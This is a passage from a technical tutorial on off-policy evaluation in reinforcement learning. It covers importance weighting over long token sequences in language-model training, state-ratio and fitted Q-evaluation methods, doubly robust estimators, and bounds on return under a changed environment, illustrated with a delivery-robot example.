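The average weight here is 0.5 when it should be close to 1, which hints at the problem, but only someone who knows P and Q exactly can check this. Self-normalised weighting is popular partly because it works when people know the weights only up to a constant factor, and in that case the average weight is uninformative. Even with exact weights, small regions are hard to notice. In the weather example, the average weight varies by about 0.03 by chance, which would hide an underpass that 2% of deliveries use. Knowing the town's routes would be more useful than any statistic from the log.

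### Weights over long token sequences

Companies that train language models now use importance weights over far longer sequences than a robot's 100 steps. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. In reinforcement learning, a fast program called an inference engine usually generates the responses, and a separate trainer computes the updates to the model. The two programs do their arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same model. The trainer needs an average under its own distribution but has samples from the engine's. This average is a gradient (the direction in which to change the model) rather than a success rate, but the weights behave the same way.

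*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the engine's and the trainer's probabilities differed little on average but by up to 1.0, the largest difference possible, for some tokens. According to *LongCat-Next* (2026), a single bad token often triggers the collapse of a whole response. The engine may give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer about 0.01, while their probabilities for the other tokens differ by about 0.001. The bad token then multiplies the weight of the whole response by about 0.025, which a cap on large weights would not correct.

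A sequence-level weight is the product of the ratios for all tokens in a response, while a token-level weight uses only the ratio for the token being weighted. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the token-level ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies token-level weights as a first-order approximation. If each ratio is 1 + δ_t, the product is close to 1 + Σδ_t when the δ_t are tiny. With 1,000 tokens and a ratio of 1.0001 for each, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With a ratio of 1.002, the product is 7.4 and the approximation gives 3.

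Even token-level weights can have a large variance. Yu and colleagues measured them on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. The engine and the trainer sometimes route a token through different parts, which can make their probabilities diverge sharply. The published figures imply a mean squared weight of about 23 per token, so the effective sample size is about 4% of the tokens.

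Trainers therefore cap the ratio at a constant or drop tokens whose ratio falls outside an interval, and some apply the same rules to the product of the ratios over the whole response. Yu and colleagues argue that a constant cap mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about, because the same disagreement between the programs moves those tokens' ratios further from 1. Their cap is 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token. With λ = 1, the cap would be 1.5 for p = 0.5 and 1.01 for p = 0.99. In their own tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this cap had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks.

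A second source of mismatch is delay, since the engine often generates with an old copy of the model while the trainer continues to update it. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two sources separately on small Qwen3 models learning a number puzzle. An engine with low-precision arithmetic produced token log-probabilities that differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 each, and this gap hardly changed during the 40 training steps. Summed over a long response, the difference was 8.9, or a factor of about 7,000 in the sequence-level weight. With token-level weights capped at 2, the trained model was still as close to one trained on fresh, exact samples as two such models were to each other. Without weights, the distance was 12.7 times as large.

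With an old copy of the model, the summed difference instead grew by about 0.7 at every training step. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 0.2% of test puzzles after training without weights, 20.9% with capped token weights, and 46.5% with fresh samples. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, capped weights worked until step 11, then failed at the same step that the effective sample size of the token weights fell below half of the batch. A calculation that assumed normally distributed log-ratios had predicted this drop at step 14. The weights had a heavier tail than that assumption implies, so the drop came earlier than the average difference suggested.

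*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch grows as training proceeds, and disputes that it is a fixed numerical error. It found that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly became longer worked better than standard importance weights. Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps on small models, so they can't rule out that the numerical part of the mismatch also grows in longer training.

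To address delay, Li and colleagues propose copying the current model to the engine whenever the effective sample size falls below half, so that the engine generates new responses from the current model. In their tests on the larger model, this prevented collapses that clipping the weights alone did not prevent. The engineers with the delivery robot could likewise collect new episodes with a new policy, but they would have to run it on the street.

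## Estimating with state ratios and learned value functions

The weight of a 50-step episode varies so much because it is a product of 50 action ratios. A new policy may almost never repeat a whole episode recorded under the old policy, but it will often visit the same states. Methods that weight single steps, or learn a value for each state, can therefore use parts of many recorded episodes.

### The ratio of state distributions

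Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, give each recorded step its own weight. Write d_π(s) for the share of its time that the target policy spends in state s, and d_β(s) for the behaviour policy's share. Then

> mean reward per step under π = E_β[ d_π(s)/d_β(s) · π(a | s)/β(a | s) · r ]

The state ratio d_π/d_β corrects for how often the robot is in a state, and the action ratio π/β corrects for what it does there. For discounted returns, both state distributions give less weight to later steps.

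Suppose the two options in the earlier two-action example are the left and right sides of the pavement, and the robot's state is simply the side it took last. The old policy spends half its time on each side, and the new one spends 70% of its time on the left. The state ratio is 1.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and the action ratio takes the same two values. Under the old policy the last choice and the next one are independent, so the mean squared weight of a step is

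> 1.16 × 1.16 = 1.35

whether the episode has 10 steps or 10,000. The whole-episode weight had a mean square of 1,700 after 50 steps. If every step earned a reward of 1, the right answer would be 1. From 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, the standard error would then be about 1.3 with whole-episode weights and 0.004 with exact step weights.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a ring of states. If the old policy moves clockwise with probability 0.7 and the new one moves anticlockwise with probability 0.7, both visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere. The mean squared weight is 1.76 for a single step and about 2 trillion for a 50-step episode.

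State ratios help because different routes can lead to the same state. At a given step, the state ratio times the action ratio equals the average whole-episode weight of all episodes that took that action in that state. Fewer routes lead to the same state if the state contains information about the past. Suppose the left side drains the battery faster, and the state includes the battery charge and the time. The charge and time together determine how often the robot has chosen left, and the mean squared weight at step 50 is back at 1,700. In a language model, the state is the whole text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so exact state ratios would not help.

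### Learning the ratio from a balance equation

The engineers can't count how often the new policy visits each state, because the log has no episodes of that policy, and they can't calculate it without knowing the environment's dynamics. If the robot earns its only reward at the doorstep and all episodes have the same length, the state ratio at the doorstep is the new policy's success rate divided by the old one's. The engineers can estimate the old policy's success rate from the log, so knowing this ratio would give them the new policy's success rate.

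The log does show where each action led, and this is enough to identify the ratio. In the long run, the time that a policy spends in a state s′ must match the flow into s′ from other states. Liu and colleagues rewrite this condition for data from the old policy. A function w is the state ratio, up to a constant factor, exactly when for every s′

> average of w(s) · π(a | s)/β(a | s) over the recorded steps that lead to s′ = w(s′)

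On the pavement, every step that leads to the left side has an action ratio of 1.4 and is equally likely to have started on either side. The equation therefore gives w(left) = 1.4 × [w(left) + w(right)]/2. The average of w over the data must be 1, so w(left) = 1.4 and w(right) = 0.6.

With continuous readings such as position and speed, two recorded steps hardly ever lead to exactly the same state, so there is nothing to average. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the imbalance by a test function f and average over the whole log:

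> average of [w(s) · π(a | s)/β(a | s) − w(s′)] · f(s′) = 0

Liu and colleagues search for the ratio w that minimises the largest imbalance over a chosen set of test functions. For discounted returns, the condition has an extra term for the starting states. They prove that when the test function f is the target policy's value function, the imbalance equals the error of the estimate. The test functions therefore need to include the value function, or something close to it, and the class of candidate ratios needs to include the true ratio. The method also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities and data from every state that the target policy visits.

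### Fitted Q-evaluation

Engineers can also learn the value function itself and skip the weights. Fitted Q-evaluation works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the reward of the last step from its state and action.
2. For each recorded step just before that, add the recorded reward to the predicted value of the next state, using the action that the new policy would choose there.
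3. Fit a new regression that predicts these sums from the state and action.
4. Repeat back to the first step, and average the predictions over the starting states with the new policy's actions.

When a task has no fixed end, the program uses one function for all steps. It multiplies the next value by γ and repeats the regression until the function stops changing. The method does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities. The last step can also average over the starting states of the deployment town instead of those in the log.

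Suppose a log has 1,000 episodes, of which half left the depot through the park and half along the high street. The robot reached a bridge in 450 of the park episodes and 350 of the others, and broke down in the rest. At the bridge it crossed slowly 400 times, with 360 deliveries, and fast 400 times, with 280 deliveries. The new policy always takes the park and crosses slowly. The regression for the bridge gives a slow crossing a value of 360/400 = 0.9. Each park episode then has a target of 0.9 if it reached the bridge and 0 if it did not, which gives

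> 450 × 0.9 / 500 = 0.81

The standard error is 0.018, compared with 0.051 for ordinary whole-episode weights and 0.022 for self-normalised ones. The improvement comes from using all 400 slow crossings, whereas whole-episode weights use only the about 225 that followed a trip through the park.

Pooling the crossings is valid only if the recorded state contains everything that affects their outcome. Suppose robots arrive from the high street with wet wheels, which the log omits. If slow crossings succeed in 216 of 225 cases after the park and 144 of 175 after the high street, the new policy's true success rate is 0.9 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86. Fitted Q-evaluation would still give 0.81, while whole-episode weighting would be right on average.

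### When the regression amplifies its own errors

The bridge example uses a separate average for each place and action. Larger problems need a regression that shares information between states, and this regression can fail even if it can represent the right answer. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives an example with six upper states, one lower state and a discount factor of 0.95. The only feature is 0.1 in the upper states and 1 in the lower one, and the true value function equals that feature. The published ratios imply that the lower state accounts for 5% of the data but 79% of the target policy's time.

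Suppose the coefficient is 0.1 too high. The lower state's value is then 0.1 too high, and the targets for the upper states are nearly 0.1 too high, because most of those states lead to the lower one. Raising the prediction for an upper state by 0.1 requires raising the coefficient by 1. The few data points from the lower state partly limit this increase, but each round still multiplies the error by 2.1. An initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1.7 in ten rounds.

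The example satisfies realisability, meaning the function class contains the target policy's true value function. It lacks completeness, which requires that for every function in the class, the reward plus the discounted expected next value is also in the class. Most guarantees for fitted Q-evaluation assume completeness because each round fits a target computed from the previous round's function, which is usually not the true value function. A table with a separate entry for every state and action is always complete. Adding functions to a smaller class can destroy completeness, since their updates must be in the class too. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people can rarely check completeness in practice.

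The guarantees also assume coverage, commonly measured by the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. The coefficient is 1.96 in the pavement example and 15.8 in the seven-state example.

Van der Laan and Kallus show that weighting the regression by the state-action ratio can restore stability. In the seven-state example, the multiplier falls from 2.1 to 0.8 because the weighted regression concentrates on the state where the target policy spends most of its time.

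### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts from a learned value function Q̂ and uses weights to correct it:

> mean of Q̂(s₁, π) + mean over episodes of Σ_t w_t · [r_t + Q̂(s_{t+1}, π) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here Q̂(s, π) is the value of s when the target policy chooses the action, and w_t is the state-action ratio at step t. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* used products of action ratios as the weights instead. The estimator has the same structure as prediction-powered inference, where a simulator made the forecast and real trials measured its error.

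If Q̂ is correct, the bracket averages zero for every state and action, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, the weighted average equals an average over episodes of the target policy. In such an episode, the value that each bracket adds for the next state cancels, on average, with the value that the following bracket subtracts. The value of the starting state cancels with the first term, which leaves only the rewards, whatever Q̂ is.

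In the bridge example, suppose the engineers' Q̂ gives a slow crossing 0.8 when the true value is 0.9, and therefore gives the depot 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The new policy crosses slowly in 90% of its episodes and the old one in 40%, so the correct weight for a slow crossing is 2.25. The log's 400 slow crossings each have an average residual of 0.1, and the estimate is

> 0.72 + 0.4 × 2.25 × 0.1 = 0.81

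Now suppose the weight is also wrong, at 2 instead of 2.25. Applying it to the rewards alone gives 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, an error of 0.09, and the value function alone also gives an error of 0.09. Combining the two gives 0.72 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.80, an error of 0.01. Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound of this kind, in which the estimate's error is at most a constant times the product of the ratio's error and the average size of the residual.

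The product is small only if at least one part is accurate in the states the target policy reaches. With the drought log, Q̂ for wet streets would be a guess that no recorded step could correct. The estimate also still has sampling error, which can be larger than that of fitted Q-evaluation when large weights multiply noisy rewards.

### An exponential lower bound

In ordinary regression, if a linear function of d features fits the truth exactly (realisability) and the data vary in every direction of the feature space, a number of samples polynomial in d gives accurate predictions everywhere. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that this no longer holds over many steps. Even when the value function of every policy is linear in the features and the data cover the features as evenly as possible, any estimator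 may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of steps, to estimate a policy's value within a constant error with 90% probability.

In their hard case, each of the H levels has d/2 ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state at the next level, and the other leads to the corresponding ordinary state at that level. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. The log contains every pairing of an ordinary state with an action, in equal proportions, but no special states.

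The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by √(d/2) so that the vector has length 1. A linear value function must therefore give the special state √(d/2) times the average value of that action in the ordinary states, which is double the average when d = 8. The first action in an ordinary state leads to the special state one level below, so its value is already doubled, and the next special state up doubles it again.

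The only informative rewards in the log are at the last level, where ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 with a mean of r₀. Wang and colleagues set the special states' unseen rewards so that all the value functions are exactly linear. With d = 8 and H = 10, the value from the first special state is 2¹⁰ r₀, which is 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = 1/1,024. An estimator has to distinguish between these two values of r₀, which takes on the order of a million samples. For H = 20, it takes about a trillion.

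The difficulty comes from extrapolating to states that the log never contains, where a linear rule magnifies each error and passes it on to the next level. The size of the state space is not the cause, since the ten-level version has only 50 states. Wang and colleagues also construct a version with random transitions and fixed rewards, and prove a separate exponential bound for logs from a single policy.

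The theorem covers the worst case. The engineers could avoid it if the log contained the special states in reasonable proportions, because they could then observe those states' rewards directly. Completeness together with well-covered features would also be enough. The hard case lacks completeness because the value function is linear only with exactly the right rewards, and updating a slightly wrong function gives one that is not linear. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the squared error of the linear form of fitted Q-evaluation. The bound grows with a product of one factor per step for the mismatch between the data and the target policy. Over 50 steps, this product is about 117 if every factor is 1.1 and about 10¹⁵ if every factor is 2.

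### Fitted occupancy ratios without completeness

Van der Laan and Kallus iterate on the ratio instead of the value function, in a method called fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE). It starts with a ratio of 1 for every recorded state and action. In each round, the program weights the recorded steps by the current ratio, moves each one to its recorded next state, and draws the action that the target policy would take there. It mixes these pairs with starting states in the proportions γ and 1 − γ. Then it fits a model h of the logarithm of the ratio between this mixture and the data by minimising

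> log(mean of e^h over the data) − (1 − γ) · mean of h over starting pairs − γ · weighted mean of h over next pairs

Without fitting error, each round multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ratio by at most γ. At γ = 0.95, about 90 rounds reduce it by a factor of 100. The fitting step uses the same divergence to measure error, so it does not undo this reduction if the class is convex and contains the true ratio. In fitted Q-evaluation, the two steps measure error differently, because the update shrinks error measured under the target policy while the regression minimises error measured under the data.

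FORE therefore makes no assumption about the class of value functions and doesn't require any class to be complete. Instead, it assumes that the class of ratios contains the true ratio or a good approximation. It doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, but the data must include the starting states and the next states, with the target policy's actions. Wang and colleagues' hard case violates this data condition because its special states never appear in the log, so the two results are compatible.

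When coverage fails, a second version learns a classifier for the states and actions that the data cover, and stops counting at the first uncovered one. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V is the target policy's mean reward per step, with later steps discounted, and m is the discounted share of its time before stopping, then

> V_stopped ≤ V ≤ V_stopped + (1 − m) · r_max

The drought log gives a simple check of the formula. If each delivery counts as a single step, the dry episodes give m = 0.6 and V_stopped = 0.57, and the formula produces the same range as before, 0.57 to 0.97. The inequality holds for the exact stopped value, but the program has only an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the classifier.

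Van der Laan and Kallus tested this version on simulated problems in which they removed coverage for between a quarter and all of the contexts. With 10,000 training samples, its median error in the stopped value was 0.007, compared with 0.124 for ordinary FORE with clipped ratios and 0.315 for ordinary FORE without clipping. The other two methods estimate a different quantity when coverage fails, so the comparison mainly shows that clipping the ratios afterwards cannot replace detecting where coverage is missing. With full coverage, the stopped and ordinary versions had similar errors in the ratio.

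### Coverage for linear value functions

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, keep the assumption of a linear value function and drop completeness. They study LSTDQ, an older method that solves for the coefficients directly instead of repeating a regression. Let φ be the feature vector of a recorded state and action, and φ′ that of the next state with the target policy's action. LSTDQ solves Aθ = b, where

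> A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] and b = E[φr]

In the seven-state example, each round of regression multiplies the coefficient error by 2.1, so repeated regression diverges. Solving the equation still gives the right answer, because zero is the only error that stays the same when multiplied by 2.1. If the multiplier were close to 1, A would be close to zero, and small sampling errors would have large effects on the solution.

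Amortila and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, the error in the expected return is at most of the order of V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C ln(1/δ)/n). Here V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded steps, which the theory treats as independent, and C is what they call feature-dynamics coverage:

> C = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀

where φ₀ is the mean starting feature vector under the target policy and Σ = E[φφᵀ]. To interpret C, take the best linear prediction of the next features from the current ones, and apply it repeatedly from φ₀. If the discounted sum of the predicted features converges, C measures how far that sum lies outside the directions in which the data vary. With a separate feature for every state and action, C is simply the mean squared state-action ratio, about 1.35 on the pavement. Under completeness, the linear predictions are exact and C equals the usual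 measure of linear coverage.

Linear evaluation is feasible when C is small, and the same calculation shows that C is very large in Wang and colleagues' hard case. With d = 8, the true feature vector of a special state always has length 1, but its linear prediction doubles at every level. The undiscounted version of C therefore grows fourfold per level, the same rate as the lower bound.

Unlike C, an older measure based on the smallest singular value of A changes if engineers multiply all the features by a constant. Engineers can also compute C from the log's averages, and Amortila and colleagues give a second bound that uses this version but has an extra factor that depends on d. The bound assumes that the value function is linear, and a small C doesn't show that it is.

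| Method | The function class must contain | Completeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | True value function | Usually needed | States and actions that the target policy meets |
| Ratio from balance equation | True ratio, and a value function among the tests | Not needed if the tests include the value function | States and actions that the target policy meets |
| FORE | True ratio | Not needed | Starting pairs and next pairs under the target policy |
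| LSTDQ | True value function, linear in the features | Not needed | Small C |

### Comparisons of the estimators

In 2018, Liu and colleagues compared their state-ratio estimator with whole-episode and per-decision weighting. One test used a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with 2,000 states, modified to run without end. The target policy came from 1,000 rounds of training, and the behaviour policies mixed it with a version from round 950. The state-ratio estimator was almost as accurate as running the target policy, and it improved as the recordings grew longer, while the weighting methods got worse. It also did better than standard weighting on a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. The comparison left out fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimators, so these tests don't show which of the newer methods is best.

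Van der Laan and Kallus compared more of these methods in 2026, on an artificial problem with one continuous state variable and one continuous action. They chose the rewards so that a class of three functions contained the true value function but was not complete. They gave the ratio methods a class that contained the true ratio. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the policy's value over 300 repetitions with 10,000 recorded steps each.

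| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Value function from a balance condition (MQL) | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation weighted by FORE's ratio | 0.052 |
| Ratio from a balance condition (MWL) | 0.319 |
| FORE's ratio applied to the rewards | 0.428 |
| DualDICE, another ratio method | 0.543 |
| Ordinary linear fitted Q-evaluation | 41,800 |

FORE had the most accurate ratios at every sample size, but MWL estimated the value more accurately. This is possible because an error in the ratio matters more where rewards are large, and errors in different states can cancel. The value-based methods had an advantage because their three-function class was exactly right. With 5,000 recorded steps, when van der Laan and Kallus lengthened the effective horizon, the error of the direct ratio methods grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially.

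The design of this problem guarantees that ordinary fitted Q-evaluation fails, so the failure is little evidence of how often the method fails in real applications. The method works well on the pavement or at the bridge, where a table of averages is complete.

### Choosing settings without deployment data

Each method has settings that can change the estimate, such as the features, the size of a network, the set of test functions and the number of rounds. In supervised learning, engineers choose such settings by comparing predictions with held-out labels. The labels needed here are the new policy's returns, which a log from the old policy does not contain. Researchers who know the true value in a simulation can tune against it, and van der Laan and Kallus deliberately gave the rival ratio methods favourable test functions. An engineer with only a log may get larger errors from the same estimator.

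The squared difference between Q̂(s, a) and r + Q̂(s′, π) on held-out steps is a biased measure for comparing learned value functions. In the bridge log, the function that minimises it gives a slow crossing a value of 0.65 instead of the true 0.9, and the new policy a success rate of 0.59 instead of 0.81. The bias arises because the squared difference includes the variation in Q̂(s′, π) that comes from whether the robot happens to reach the bridge, and a lower value for the bridge reduces that variation. More data would not remove the bias. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids it within each round by holding the next value fixed, but the bias remains when finished value functions are compared by their squared differences.

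Some settings can be chosen without deployment data. Liu and colleagues set the width of their test functions to the median distance between data points. Steier suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the held-out residuals grow with the horizon, which would indicate that the features are inadequate. Amortila and colleagues point out that LSTDQ is useful for choosing between models because it relies only on realisability.

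The engineers can also test estimator settings on policies whose returns they know. Their log contains episodes from earlier checkpoints, so they can hide one checkpoint's returns, estimate them from the other checkpoints' episodes, and see which settings come closest. Settings that work for a policy close to the data may still fail for one that behaves very differently. If settings that did equally well in these tests give very different estimates for the new policy, the spread of those estimates indicates the uncertainty better than any single standard error.

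| Horizon | Coverage | Behaviour probabilities | Value model | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few steps | Good | Recorded | None or poor | Whole-episode or per-decision weights |
| A few steps | Good | Recorded | Fair | Doubly robust, with action ratios |
| Long, with states that recur | Good | Recorded | Poor | State ratios from the balance equation, or FORE |
| Long | Good | Missing | Poor | FORE |
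| Long | Good | Recorded or missing | Good | Fitted Q-evaluation, with a doubly robust correction if the ratio is learnable |
| Long | Small C | Recorded or missing | Linear, perhaps not complete | LSTDQ |
| Any | Gaps | Recorded or missing | Any | Coverage-stopped bound, or new episodes |

All of these choices assume that actions have the same consequences in deployment as in the log. Engineers can replace the logged starting states with the town's, but if the town's wet kerbs are more slippery than the recorded ones, every learned ratio and value will still reflect conditions on the recorded streets.

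## Bounding the effect of a changed environment

If the town's kerbs are more slippery than the recorded ones and nobody has driven the robot there, the engineers have no deployment episodes to average. They would need the probabilities of events on the new streets to reweight the old episodes. They may still know how far those streets can differ from the training streets. If they also assume how much such differences can affect the return, they can bound the change in expected return.

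### The simulation lemma

Fix the policy, and suppose that rewards and starting states are the same in training and deployment but the transition probabilities differ. Total variation measures that difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the robot skids on 1% of turns in the town and never skidded in training, the total variation for a turn is at least 0.01. Suppose it is at most ε for every state and action. The simulation lemma then takes four steps:

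1. The value of a state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′. The rewards cancel, so V_dep(s) − V_train(s) = γ(E_dep[V_dep(s′)] − E_train[V_train(s′)]).
2. Adding and subtracting E_dep[V_train(s′)] splits this into γE_dep[V_dep(s′) − V_train(s′)] and γ(E_dep[V_train(s′)] − E_train[V_train(s′)]).
3. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, all values lie in a range of width 2R_max/(1 − γ). Averages of V_train under the two distributions can therefore differ by at most ε times that width.
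4. Let Δ be the largest difference between V_dep and V_train in any state. Then Δ ≤ γΔ + 2γεR_max/(1 − γ), which gives

> Δ ≤ 2γεR_max / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198. Every return lies between −100 and 100, so two returns can never differ by more than 200. If rewards are never negative, the range in step 3 is half as wide and the bound falls to 99, but the largest possible difference also falls to 100. The engineers would need an ε of about 0.0005 to reduce the general bound to 10.

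We can get a somewhat better bound by comparing two robots, one in each environment, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible, so that their paths diverge with probability at most ε per step. For rewards between 0 and R_max, adding up the discounted rewards they could earn after diverging gives a bound of γεR_max/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)), or about 50 with the same numbers. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because a changed environment can reduce the return by this much. A robot that earns 1 at every step and never breaks down has a return of 100. If it breaks down with probability 0.01 per step and earns nothing afterwards, its return is about 50.

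The same squared factor appears in bounds for a changed policy. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen policy by combining it with a second one. They bound the loss by a penalty with the coefficient 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 at γ = 0.99. The largest total variation between the two policies in their experiments was close to 1. They call the bound loose and do not claim that it predicts returns.

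Engineers who know where the environments differ can do much better than a single worst-case ε. Repeating step 2 along an episode gives an exact equation for the change in expected return:

> J_dep − J_train = expected sum over steps of [E_dep[V_train(s′)] − E_train[V_train(s′)]]

without discounting, where the outer expectation is over episodes in deployment. Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps, and wet streets matter only at three crossings, where the robot becomes four points more likely to skid and break down. If its chance of success at a crossing is otherwise 0.9, the drop is at most 3 × 0.04 × 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Someone who knew only that ε is at most 0.04 everywhere would have to allow for a drop of up to 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

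### Measuring the difference in metres

Total variation does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. If the robot always takes 1.0 metres to stop on dry stone and 1.1 metres on wet stone, the two stopping distances never coincide, so the total variation between their distributions is 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.1 metres.

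A function that changes by at most L per metre has averages under two distributions that differ by at most L · W₁. Applying this to the exact equation, and allowing for different starting states, gives

> |J_dep − J_train| ≤ L [W₁(starts) + (H − 1) · W₁(transitions)]

where L limits how fast V_train changes with the state, and W₁(transitions) is the largest distance for any state and action. If moving the robot by a metre changes its chance of success by at most 0.01, and each of 100 steps ends at most a centimetre from where it would have ended in training, success changes by at most one percentage point.

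This smoothness assumption is strong. If the robot's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over the ten centimetres at the edge of a kerb, L is at least 8 and the bound is about 7.9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The engineers can't confirm L from a log that contains few episodes near kerbs. Their difficulty is now estimating the shape of the value function rather than the transition probabilities.

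### A bound on the gap in rational value risk

Qian and colleagues define rational value risk as the total shortfall of an episode's actions from the best ones. They bound the gap between its expected and empirical versions by combining a Wasserstein bound with a bound on the error from finite training. To compute the empirical version, they evaluate the final policy's actions in the states recorded during T training episodes, using the optimal values of the training environment.

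They split the difference between the two risks into an extrinsic gap, which comes from the changed environment, and an intrinsic gap, which comes from earlier policies and a finite sample. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most

> 2L_s H · W₁(starts) + 2H² L_s(L_p + 1) · W₁(transitions)
>
> \+ 2L_Π H√(2 ln|A|) + 4 Σ_h Rad_h + 6H²√(ln(4H/δ)/(2T))

where |A| is the number of actions and Rad_h is the Rademacher complexity of the value functions at step h. The top line bounds the extrinsic gap. In the line below it are the allowance for earlier policies, the allowance for a flexible class of value functions, and the sampling error. Every term has an extra factor of 2 because the loss subtracts one value from another.

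| Assumption | Requirement | Where it fails or gives a useless constant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent episodes | The states recorded at step h are independent across episodes | Any training run that learns from its own episodes |
| Smooth values, L_s | The optimal value after a policy's action changes by at most L_s per unit of distance between states | Kerbs and cliff edges |
| Slow spread, L_p | Each step adds at most L_p · W₁(transitions) to the distance between training and deployment states | Small steering errors that grow |
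| Smooth response, L_Π | Changing the policy by d in total variation changes average values by at most L_Π d | One choice that sends the robot into another part of town |
| Small updates | The KL divergence between successive policies is at most 4 ln\|A\|/T² | An agent that switches its preferred action |

If the transitions are the same in both environments and only the starts differ, the slow-spread assumption requires that the distance between the two state distributions never grows. This rules out many physical systems, in which the distance does grow. If each step multiplied an existing difference by 1.1, a centimetre of new error per step would add up to more than a kilometre after 100 steps, compared with one metre under the assumption (with L_p = 1).

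With the numbers from the last example, L_s = 0.01 and L_p = 1, the transition term for a centimetre of difference is 2 × 100² × 0.01 × 2 × 0.01 = 4. This makes the bound uninformative for a robot that either delivers its parcel or fails, because its expected risk can't exceed 1. The term falls to 0.1 only if each step in deployment ends within a quarter of a millimetre of its counterpart in training. The proof gives about half the published term, because its sum over steps is H(H − 1)/2, which Qian and colleagues round up to H².

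Most of the excess comes from adding a separate bound for every step. The optimal value at each step depends on all later transitions, so the sum counts a change at step 50 about 50 times. In a single environment, the total expected loss equals the best possible return minus the policy's return. A direct argument could therefore bound the changes in those two returns, each of which would grow with H instead of H². This argument would need the policy's own value function to be smooth, which differs from the theorem's assumption and may be harder to satisfy, because the robot can't recover from some positions near the kerb that a perfect driver could.

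The allowance for changed rewards is also larger than necessary. If each reward can differ by up to φ between the environments, Qian and colleagues add H(H + 1)φ to their bound, which is about 40 when H = 200 and φ = 0.001. But no policy's return can change by more than Hφ = 0.2, so the shortfall from the best return can change by at most 0.4.

### Earlier policies and the number of episodes

The allowance for earlier policies, or policy drift, stays the same however many episodes the engineers record. It is also looser than a bound that follows directly from the paper's smooth-response assumption. Under that assumption, the average value at each step changes by at most L_Π times the total variation between the final policy and an earlier one. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the change is at most L_Π. Qian and colleagues instead derive a bound of L_Π√(2 ln|A|), where the square root is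 1.18 for two actions, 1.67 for four and 1.89 for six. Replacing the square root with 1 gives a tighter bound whenever the agent has at least two actions, and makes the small-updates assumption unnecessary.

That assumption is also strict. With 5,000 episodes and six actions, a policy could change its action probabilities in any state by no more than 0.04 percentage points per update. The paper's experiments use DQN with a rule that almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value. When an update changes which action has the highest estimate, the probability of the newly preferred action jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

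For H = 200 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 240,000 × √(4.84/T). If the loss at each step could be as large as all the remaining rewards, the total loss would be at most 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100, and the sampling term alone exceeds this until T reaches about 690. The expected risk in deployment has a tighter limit of 200, because it is a shortfall in return, and the sampling term stays above that until about 7 million episodes. Reducing the term to 10 would take 2.8 billion episodes. By contrast, about 740 fresh episodes of the frozen policy are enough to estimate its expected return in the same environment to within 10, with the same confidence.

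The theorem needs far more data partly because it covers every policy in a class and every step at once. It also relies on independent episodes in a way that a simple average doesn't. The proof by Qian and colleagues replaces one recorded episode, keeps the others fixed, and bounds the effect on the largest gap over all policies. In a real run, a different first episode changes the next policy and therefore every later episode. Versions of Rademacher complexity for dependent sequences could probably repair the proof, but they can be larger than the standard version.

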